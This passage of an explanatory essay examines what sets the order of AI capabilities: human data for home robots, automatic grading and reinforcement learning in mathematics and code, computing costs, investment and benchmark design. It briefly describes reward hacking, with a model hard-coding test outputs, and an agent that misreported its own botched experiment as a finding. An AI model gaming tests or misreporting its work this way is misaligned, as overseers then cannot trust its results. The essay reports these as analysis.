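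Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its new model, Helix 2.5. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold a towel and put it in a basket. It completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A second model with the same design and training on the three tasks, but without the Index recordings of people, completed 9%. According to 腾讯科技, Helix 2.5 started from random numbers and pretrained only on Index, whereas the previous version started from a model that already understood images and text. The improvement therefore came from the recordings, which is unusually direct evidence that a lack of data had held the robot back.

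Figure had trained the robot on all three tasks in other places, but the homes and objects were new to it. 爱范儿 reports that each task made up at most 1.90% of the Index data. At Index's current rate of growth, though, 1.90% of a single day's recordings would still be 40 days' worth of recordings of one chore. The 56% success rate also leaves out how long the robot took. It gives no credit for partial success either, so the robot might seem better to an owner than the rate suggests. For example, a robot that put away each toy successfully 96% of the time would clear all 14 only about 56% of the time.

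Sunday tested a single chore, folding clothes, more thoroughly. Its *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the company's robot, Memo, folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes that were new to the model. Sunday also pretrained versions of the model on different amounts of its human data, gave each version the same further training, and tested each one 50 times in each setting.

| Share of pretraining data used | Success in familiar settings | Success in new settings |
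|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Without the human data, the robot could fold laundry well in the places where it had practised and almost nowhere else. A demonstration in a company's own laboratory would have looked nearly the same with or without that data. Most of the benefit came from the first 12% of it, so a forecast based on the total amount would have overestimated how much was needed.

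Sunday's 99.1% success rate excludes socks and underwear, which people usually pair or sort instead of folding. Sunday counted untidy folds as successes, although 74% of the folds got full marks for neatness in a separate rating. A typical garment took 2 minutes 13 seconds, so a basket of 15 would take about 33 minutes, with an 87% chance of no failures. The rate is not comparable with Figure's 56%, because Sunday counted individual garments and Figure counted whole chores.

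During the autumn trial in 20 homes, Memo carried out 121 folding missions, by the company's count. Its 99.8% record of working without remote control measures how rarely a person took over, not how well the robot folded. About six missions per home are too few to reveal a fault that occurs once a month. Other companies still depend on people when a task gets difficult. 1X sells its NEO robot for $20,000 and uses remote guidance when the robot can't finish a task alone, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

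### Why scarcity is a weak guide to dates

Less than a year passed between Goldberg's article and Sunday's 99.1%. Anyone who had used the 100,000-year gap to predict when a robot would fold laundry in a stranger's home would have been badly wrong. The comparison correctly showed which field was behind, but it could not show for how long, because that depended on how much companies would pay for recordings and how well robots could learn from them.

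The amount of data needed can also fall. Sunday trained a model on an eighth of its recordings, chosen for quality, and it folded 76% of garments successfully. A model trained on half of the recordings, chosen without regard to quality, folded 64%. After full pretraining, the robot learned a new way to fold from a single demonstration. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a rare task to a language model's training text may be cheaper than building a larger model. A developer who wants a particular skill can therefore make it arrive earlier by choosing better data or adding more examples.

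Frequency is also hard to measure for the skills forecasters care about. Nobody has counted how often web text involves organising a wedding, for example. McCoy and colleagues could count mentions of a cipher, but the same natural task can appear in training text in countless forms, which is why Huang and colleagues invented their own tasks.

Roboticists disagree about whether data will solve robotics. They held a formal debate on the question at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the field as divided. Some data will be slow to collect whatever the budget. Sunday found that the failures left after pretraining were mostly unusual cases that came up only after its robots had done a job many times in the real world.

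In other fields, models need fewer human recordings because they can generate their own practice. In mathematics, a model can write thousands of attempted proofs, and a program can grade every one. A forecast based only on the number of existing examples would still put new proofs last, because training text can't contain the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved yet.

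## How automatic checking put mathematics and code ahead

A task is checkable if a program can grade answers to it quickly and reliably. A developer who has a stock of checkable problems and a program to grade the answers can let a model practise without new human examples. Much of mathematics and programming is checkable, and training on such tasks is probably the main reason models have advanced further in those two fields than in work that most people find easier.

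### One round of practice

Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by 7 or 11. The answer is 220, though anyone who counts the 12 numbers divisible by both twice will get 232. One round of reinforcement learning on this question, in a common version of the method, has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions, say eight. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
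2. A program compares each final answer with 220 and gives one point for a match and nothing otherwise. Suppose two of the eight match.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score, 0.25, from each score. The two correct solutions get +0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the model's numbers to make the correct solutions slightly more likely and the wrong ones slightly less likely.

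Over many thousands of questions, this strengthens habits that lead to right answers, such as looking for double counting, without anyone having to demonstrate them. But the program checks only the final answer, so it also rewards a solution that reaches 220 through two mistakes that cancel out.

*Rethinking verifiability* separates problems that need an answer key, such as mathematics contest questions, from problems that a program can check without one, such as a coding task that comes with its own tests. With an answer key, a model can practise only on questions that somebody has already worked out, and its developer has to hope that the skill carries over to new ones.

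### Why pretraining has to come first

If all eight solutions had been wrong, the round would have taught the model nothing. Every score would have equalled the average of zero, so the software would have had no reason to favour one solution over another. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of G attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^G

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 16 | At least one success in 1,000 |
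|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.1% |

An untrained model is far below the bottom row. If it picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it will write a particular ten-token solution about once in 10^47 attempts. Pretraining on human writing raises the chance of success enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

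After that, each improvement makes the next one easier. When a model's success rate on a kind of problem rises from 1% to 10%, the share of its 16-attempt rounds with at least one success rises from 15% to 81%. This may help explain why ability in a checkable field can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly.

Even a useful round teaches the model little for its length. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each problem from AIME, an American school contest, and a later version about 23,000. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail grade gives it at most one bit of information about the whole solution. It therefore needs an enormous number of graded attempts. At ten minutes per solution, a teacher would need 19 years without a break to mark a million.

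### Wei's rule

Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, turned this into a forecasting rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). He argued that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. By "easy to check" he meant five things:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
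3. A developer can check many solutions at once.
4. The check closely tracks how good the solution really is.
5. The check can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. A program can immediately measure any proposed arrangement, and Google's AlphaEvolve system made progress on such problems by proposing solutions, measuring them and revising them. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties.

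He also pointed out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing beforehand. Reading someone else's code to see whether it works is tedious, but running a good set of tests takes moments. Programmers had been writing such tests for decades to catch their own mistakes, so software was ready for this kind of training before anyone planned it.

Wei's main evidence was that AI had solved most of the benchmarks people had proposed. But he wrote that a benchmark without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular, so there are few benchmarks of hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

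The ten milestones from the 2016 survey offer a fairer test, because the organisers did not choose them for easy grading. A program can grade five of them: Angry Birds, StarCraft, Python code, the Putnam and theorems. By Wei's rule, each of these should arrive before laundry, the essay, Lego, the 5 km race and the song. The dates used earlier settle the order of 17 of those 25 pairs, and the rule gets 13 right, or 76%. The researchers' forecasts gave an order for 14 of the 17 and got two right.

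That is a large improvement, but Wei had the benefit of hindsight because Python and the essay had both arrived before he wrote. Python also came too early to count as evidence for his explanation, because models learned to write simple code mainly from pretraining. All four of the rule's errors involve the essay, which no program could grade reliably and which models also learned to write from pretraining. The rule is therefore more useful for forecasting what models will learn after pretraining than what they will learn from it.

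### Mathematics from 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*. A year later, several systems got all 42 points.

The setters of these contests have already solved the problems, but in October 2026 OpenAI published results on unsolved ones. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the papers covered 372 problems. That is roughly one in eleven of the approximately 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A day after publishing the papers, OpenAI withdrew three of them because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that paper.

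The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, ten years after researchers had predicted that AI would take 50 years to prove theorems fit for top journals. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects accounts of how it was found. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude for months and guided it throughout, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The October papers are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone, although the Riemann hypothesis is a far greater result.

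Alpöge published no readable paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Others confirmed the proof within a day, much faster than people can usually check a human proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a general form of the same hypothesis. Masullo had written the draft without AI, and according to Torres a second expert had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, Vakil posted an update saying that readers had found problems in the draft with the help of AI models.

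### What Lean checks

Published proofs leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof includes every step and that a computer checks it down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the author states a theorem and then writes its proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

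Lean is a good grader because it doesn't need an answer key. It can check a proof of a theorem nobody has proved before, so a model can practise on open problems and still get a reliable grade. It also checks the whole argument, so a proof with two mistakes that cancel out doesn't pass.

Lean can't fully explain the progress in mathematics, though. The Olympiad models of 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people marked them. More than half of OpenAI's October papers came without Lean code. Models trained on problems with known answers have evidently learned methods that also work on problems without them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, experts in Lean who worry about a rush to use it, agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems both with and without formal code.

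A successful check shows only that the code proves the formal statement written in it, which may not match the intended theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, zero is a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the claim is false, but Lean would still accept it as a well-formed statement. The opposite mistake, writing a statement that is too weak, could make a famous theorem trivially easy to prove.

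A two-line statement is easy to read, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard notes that one company's proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and that he had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed it did.

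The Riemann proof avoided this problem because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the other checks. Dozens of people ran the code successfully, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, which guards against a flaw in Lean itself.

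### Work without a fast grader

Law has nothing like Lean, so no system can write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which are good. Narayanan suggests in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that this may be why AI can't become as good at legal reasoning as at chess. A court may take a year to decide a case, and the better argument can lose because the facts were bad. A program can check that the cases a lawyer cites exist, but citing real cases is a small part of arguing well.

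Prose is also hard to check. Wei observes that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and readers also disagree about style. Mathematics allows a comparison, because the same models both find proofs and explain them. When Cotra decided that AI had met her prediction about a mathematics paper, several people objected that agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write one. In Planned Obsolescence, she described agents' writing as still poor. Three years after models learned to write a good school essay, they were better at proving new theorems than at explaining them.

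A program could check some parts of event planning, such as whether the food fits the budget and every guest has a seat. Cotra thought every component needed to organise a child's birthday party already seemed to exist, but she couldn't find a case of AI doing the whole job. She expected planning a wedding to expose agents' unreliability and poor judgement much more. A wedding planner also gets only one overall result, months after starting work, and can't repeat the wedding to see whether a different caterer would have been better.

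Epoch AI has tested models on the kinds of work its staff do, including graphic design and planning research, with staff grading the results by the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. One task, making a basic chart, had become so easy that Epoch AI dropped it from the test and now partly automates it.

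One failure from that round shows poor judgement in research. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked its calculations could have found them all correct and missed this mistake.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the findings that mattered. Although Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had about the same score on Epoch AI's index of checkable benchmarks, Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on this work.

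These comparisons support Wei's rule, but they don't isolate the effect of grading. Much of what an Epoch AI researcher knows about choosing a good experiment never gets written down, so models may lack both a grader and examples of it.

### When the grader is wrong

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, including tricks. If a program has to pass ten tests, a model can write code that recognises those ten inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Even the proof checker Lean had a bug in its kernel, fixed in 2026, that could have let it accept a false proof.

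A small error rate in grading does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a grader passes every correct answer and also passes 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 99% of the answers that pass are correct. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts, only 9% are correct, so training mostly reinforces mistakes. A developer therefore needs a much more reliable grader to teach a model research mathematics than to teach it school algebra.

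Developers now use models to grade work that no program can check. For a legal memo, a person might list criteria such as identifying the right statute and answering the strongest objection. A second model checks the memo against each criterion, and the score is the share of criteria the memo meets. This makes fast grading possible in fields that lacked it, so they could catch up sooner than one would expect from Wei's rule.

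The Epoch AI results give two reasons for caution. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and a grader with that bias would train a model to write more like existing models. Hong and colleagues also warned that a score of 65% may come from the easier requirements. A model rewarded for each criterion can raise its score by perfecting the easy ones without learning the hard one that determines whether the work is useful.

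### Easy to check and still hard

Some tasks remain difficult for AI even though success is easy to check. Cotra cites an AI system built for the card game Slay the Spire that won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up, well below a top player. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a complex board game that AI had not mastered by July. Neither result refutes Wei, because both tests measured whether a model could improve through play, without training on the game specifically. They show that AI can keep failing at a checkable task until a developer decides to train for it.

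Fields with automatic checking also advance at different speeds. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 in software. Programs also grade the computer chores in OSWorld, but models were about two years behind their level in software there. In robotics, the attempts are slow. A camera might judge a folded shirt in a moment, but at the pace of Sunday's robot, one machine would need 37 hours for 1,000 attempts, and someone would have to unfold the shirt after each one.

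The hardest checkable tasks are those where success is too rare to learn from. A program can test a guess at a 128-bit encryption key almost instantly, but there are about 3 × 10^38 possible keys, and a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one. Practice doesn't help unless the cipher has a flaw. Narayanan makes a related point about NP-complete problems, such as finding a timetable with no clashes under many constraints. A proposed timetable is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

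Wei's rule excludes such cases because it covers only solvable tasks. Nobody can be sure beforehand which unsolved problems AI can solve, so the rule is hard to use as a forecast. The success rate of current models is a better clue. A developer can raise a very low rate by starting with easier versions of the problem or by giving credit for partial progress. Otherwise the developer can only run more attempts. If a model solves a problem once in a million tries, it needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once, which is more than eight billion tokens at 12,000 tokens per attempt.

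## How computing costs and investment set the order

Eight billion tokens is a lot to use on one mathematics problem, and a developer will pay for them only if the answer is worth the price. Many capabilities depend on decisions like this, so the cost of computing and the amount people will pay should affect which ones arrive first. Hans Moravec, the roboticist after whom Moravec's paradox is named, made the best-known forecasts based on computing costs.

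### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing the brain uses, then worked out when an affordable computer could do as much. He started with the retina, because roboticists had already written programs that do part of its job.

1. A retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
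2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it has to carry out a billion instructions a second to keep up.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second.

In his 1988 book, Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10^13 calculations per second, scaling up by the number of neurons instead of by volume. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by 2020 or 2030. By 1998 he thought it would take ten times that speed, but computing was also getting cheaper faster, so he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^14 by about 2030.

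The price forecast held up well. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale for $2,000 in January 2025, does about 10^14 arithmetic operations a second. Its price was roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. The match is approximate because the card needs a computer to run in and an arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as an instruction. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate".

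The brain's computing requirement is much less certain. Erdil multiplies its 100 trillion connections by 1 to 100 firings a second to get 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough. A hundredfold range changes the forecast date by about seven years if computing per dollar doubles every year, and by about 13 if it doubles every two years. But an error in converting brain tissue into computing moves the dates of all abilities together, so it doesn't change their order.

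### Why chess beat the cheaper tasks

Moravec's paper also estimates the computing that particular abilities need.

| Ability | Instructions per second |
|---|---|
| Track a white line | 1 million |
| Follow a road | 100 million |
| Map surroundings coarsely in three dimensions | 1 billion |
| Find objects in clutter | 10 billion |
| Play chess like Deep Blue | 3 trillion |
| Match a person overall | 100 trillion |

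In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec used such figures to update his 1991 timetable. He predicted that a robot with a lizard's brainpower, about 5 billion instructions a second, would do simple chores by 2010, and that one with a person's intellect would arrive by 2040.

Finding objects in clutter takes about 1/300 as much computing as Deep Blue's chess, so it should have come much earlier if computing needs alone set the order. But when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the object-finding demonstrations that Moravec knew of still took about an hour on a slow computer. He explained that chess programmers had far better machines. Computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had to buy cheaper and cheaper ones, so their programs ran at about a million instructions a second throughout. Chess and oil exploration were exceptions. Oil exploration paid well, and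 a winning chess machine brought its maker millions of dollars' worth of free advertising, so IBM, Cray, Intel and others lent chess programmers their best hardware.

Hanson and Moravec (1998) discussed whether AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one available to any researcher. Hanson pointed out that if progress depends on the typical computer, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. One very large machine was enough for chess, at least.

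Moravec also compared the growth of computing to a flood rising over a landscape. The water had already covered arithmetic and rote memory, and had reached chess and theorem proving. He put movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks, for the evolutionary reasons behind his paradox. He was right that theorem proving would come before hand-eye coordination, but machines learned to hold a conversation long before they had dexterous hands.

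### Training a model and running it

A cheap computer as powerful as a brain might be able to run a humanlike system, but it couldn't train one in a reasonable time. Erdil estimates that a person's brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations by the age of 30. A computer doing 10^15 operations a second would need about 300 years to perform 10^25. A company with 10,000 such computers could do it in about 12 days.

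In 1998, Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them, then copy the results into every robot. But he based his dates on the price of the computer that would run the finished system. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, because people would be cheaper until then.

Language models didn't have to wait for that price. A developer can pay for one enormous training run and spread the cost across millions of customers, who use the model over the internet without owning the computers it runs on. This favors abilities that work through a screen. A manufacturer can also spread training costs across many household robots, but each robot needs its own body and at least some of its own computing hardware.

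### Kaplan's figures on algorithms

How much computing an ability needs also depends on the program. In 1996 the program EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 million instructions a second, or about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions in total. By Moravec's estimate, a brain does that much computing in a second and a half. Someone trying to predict the date of the proof from the effort people had put into it would have expected it to need far more computing.

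Better training methods have had a similar effect on language models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed much more. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A commenter there points out that the very strongest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

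*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the numbers behind another of Kaplan's arguments. It compares a model's loss after pretraining, which measures how badly the model predicts text, with its score on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
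| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best, but o1 and o3 scored higher because they had much more reinforcement learning. A forecaster who ranked the models by pretraining alone would have put GPT-4.5 first, when it actually scored third.

Pretraining can also improve suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to the figures OpenAI published for its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, so the improvement may be larger for programming than for other skills.

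Algorithmic progress makes forecasts from hardware prices too slow, and it can also put them in the wrong order if it helps some skills more than others. The wait for an ability that is still too expensive to train is

years to wait = log(shortfall) / log(yearly improvement)

Here the shortfall is how many times more computing an ability needs than a developer can afford. Suppose a laundry skill has a shortfall of 10 and a mathematical skill a shortfall of 100. If the only improvement is that computing per dollar doubles every two years, laundry arrives in 6.6 years and mathematics in 13.3. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed for mathematics to a quarter each year, but not the computing needed for laundry, mathematics arrives in 2.7 years and laundry still takes 6.6. A forecaster would need a separate rate for each skill to predict the order. Anthropic has not published how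 much each new technique contributed, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

Computing still matters, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Doubling computing alone would then speed up progress by 37%. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for the growth in computing for experiments.

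Some algorithms also help mainly in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A lab that could afford only small runs might discard that technique as nearly useless.

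Regulators have also relied on forecasts based on computing power. California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, on the assumption that the abilities worth regulating appear above that threshold. Some very capable models may now fall below it, according to the Liberty Times, and in June Anthropic proposed a threshold one tenth as high.

### When automation pays for itself

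Being able to train a model doesn't settle whether anyone will use it. Automating a task saves money if

running cost + checking cost + (chance of failure × cost of correction) < wage cost

Suppose a programming task takes an engineer four hours at $100 an hour, and checking a model's code for it takes the engineer half an hour. Suppose also that the model fails 20% of the time, and the engineer then has to redo the whole task. For comparison, suppose a person paid $20 an hour takes ten minutes to fold a basket of 15 garments, and the owner can check a robot's folding at a glance. Home trials of Sunday's robot, Memo, imply that somebody has to refold one garment in 13% of baskets.

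| | Programming task | Basket of laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Wage cost | $400 | $3.33 |
| Checking | $50 | $0 |
| Average cost of correction | $80 | $0.03 |
| Most the AI can cost | $270 | $3.30 |

At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, $270 would buy almost 11 million tokens, about 900 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 used on a contest problem. Even if the model failed half the time, the engineer could spend $150 on it and break even. The calculation assumes the engineer notices every failure. A mistake that reaches customers could cost far more than $400, so good automatic tests make coding agents worth more.

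The laundry robot fails less often, but its work is worth much less. 1X's household robot costs $20,000. If it lasts three years and folds one basket a day, each basket costs about $18 before electricity, repairs and remote help. To break even, it would need to fold five or six baskets a day, which would take about three hours at Memo's speed. Weave's $8,000 laundry robot would need to fold more than two a day. Few homes produce that much washing, but a commercial laundry does, so automating the same work can pay off there first. A home robot is more likely to break even if it also cleans and tidies, or if its owner values free time in the evening at more than $20 an hour.

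Reliability also affects cost. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec describes customers who rejected mobile robots that worked perfectly for a month, then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Customers would accept a robot that ran for six months without trouble. Many earlier machines followed wires under the floor, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install, and later ones needed scarce specialists to program each route. He concluded that a robot for mundane work had to be cheap, reliable and easy for its owner to set up. He expected the first mass-market product to be a vacuum cleaner costing about $1,000. Robot vacuum cleaners did become common long before robots with arms.

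A robot also has less time to compute each action. A dropped glass falls about five centimetres in a tenth of a second and nearly five metres in a second, so a robot can't wait for a distant data centre to work out how to catch it. It has to run the fast part of its control on an onboard computer, within the limits of its battery and price. A coding agent can compute for an hour without spoiling the task, and when it finishes, another customer can use the same chips.

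### How revenue shapes what models learn

Customers' spending on one ability helps pay for the next round of training, so developers have a reason to concentrate on skills that already sell. Programming sells well because engineers are expensive and much of their work is easy to test. Models that can program also help developers with their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. That doesn't necessarily mean eight times as much progress, but a company that gets anything like that benefit will keep training its models to program even if outside customers stop paying more for it.

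OpenAI taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019 but chose to close its robotics team in 2021. That summer, GitHub launched Copilot, a programming assistant built on an OpenAI model. Investors returned to robotics after language models took off. The robotics company Figure raised $675 million in February 2024 from a group that included OpenAI, which began hiring roboticists again that year. About two and a half years after that funding, Figure tested its robots in 30 rented homes.

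This history fits the idea that investment sets the order, but data could explain much of it. When the team closed, Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, said the company could make faster progress in fields with plenty of data. Developers invest where they expect results, so fields with many examples and a good automatic grader tend to attract money. That money can then buy what a field lacks. Figure, for example, pays for recordings of people at home.

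Heavy investment does not guarantee that a capability will arrive early. Companies were spending large sums on self-driving cars years before ChatGPT because the market for transport is enormous. Yet METR found that AI was improving far more slowly at driving than at mathematics, which had a much smaller market.

### Why Angry Birds was late

Angry Birds is a better test of whether money matters, because it has most of the other advantages. The player launches birds from a slingshot at buildings to destroy the pigs inside. A program can read the score, and a model can practise without breaking anything. In 2016 researchers expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players within four years, and the best StarCraft players a year later.

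DeepMind worked on StarCraft, a professional sport with a large audience, and AlphaStar beat professionals in 2019, though not under the survey's exact conditions. Those working on Angry Birds were mainly academics, who entered programs in a small annual competition. By June 2023 no program had met the milestone, and even if a win in 2024 counts, it came five years after AlphaStar's. Hardly anyone would pay for a program that plays Angry Birds, and a company that beat the game would get little of the publicity that IBM got from chess.

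A determined researcher can solve a neglected problem with little money if it doesn't need too much computing. Checkers was also unglamorous, but Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta wrote a program, Chinook, that consistently beat the human champion from 1994 on, according to Moravec.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 may have been right about Angry Birds, even though their answers gave the wrong order for first demonstrations. The survey questions were only about feasibility, and no leading lab made a serious public attempt at the game.

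### Forecasting the money

Spending can also be hard to predict, and few people in 2016 foresaw how much companies would spend on language models. But it is often visible before its results, because companies announce funding rounds, hire teams and order chips months or years before a model is ready. Anyone who noticed the money going into household robots in 2024 had time to move laundry earlier in their forecast before the trials of 2026.

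Revenue has been easier to predict than some capabilities. Superforecasters were off by only months on the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas LEAP's experts were off by years on FrontierMath. But total revenue doesn't show how the money will be divided among skills, which matters most for the order.

A forecaster who can't predict the division can still make a conditional forecast, for example that if companies keep paying for recordings of housework, robots will fold laundry in most homes before they repair plumbing. A planner who watches what companies are buying can use that forecast. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publicly tracking how the company allocates its computing, among other things. If developers published such figures skill by skill, forecasters could see a change of priorities before it appeared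 in a product. Given Kaplan's figures, however, spending can give only limited warning, because a better algorithm can make an ability affordable without any new investment that outsiders would notice.

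## How the choice of benchmark distorts the order

Most opinions about which AI ability is ahead rest on benchmark scores. A score depends partly on the test's design, including how many steps each task has and which tasks the designer left out, so two abilities at the same level can look years apart.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task has k steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the model completes the whole task with probability p^k.

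| Chance of getting one step right | Five-step task | Twenty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Suppose the model starts out getting 50% of steps right and gains ten percentage points a year. After three years it completes only about one 20-step task in 90. A year later it completes one in eight, and a year after that, when it hardly ever gets a step wrong, it completes most of them. Its per-step accuracy rose steadily throughout, but its score on 20-step tasks stayed near zero for three years and then jumped.

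The number of steps in each task can also reverse the apparent order of two fields. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right in bookkeeping and 80% of sentences right in translation. If the bookkeeping test counts only 20-step tasks completed with every step correct, and the translation test marks one sentence at a time, the scores are 36% and 80%. Bookkeeping looks far behind translation, although the model makes mistakes on a smaller share of its steps.

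An exercise of ten simple additions that earns credit only if all ten are right is much harder than a single addition, but the arithmetic is the same. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use this example in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* to illustrate what they call amalgamation, which they describe as a common way to make a benchmark harder.

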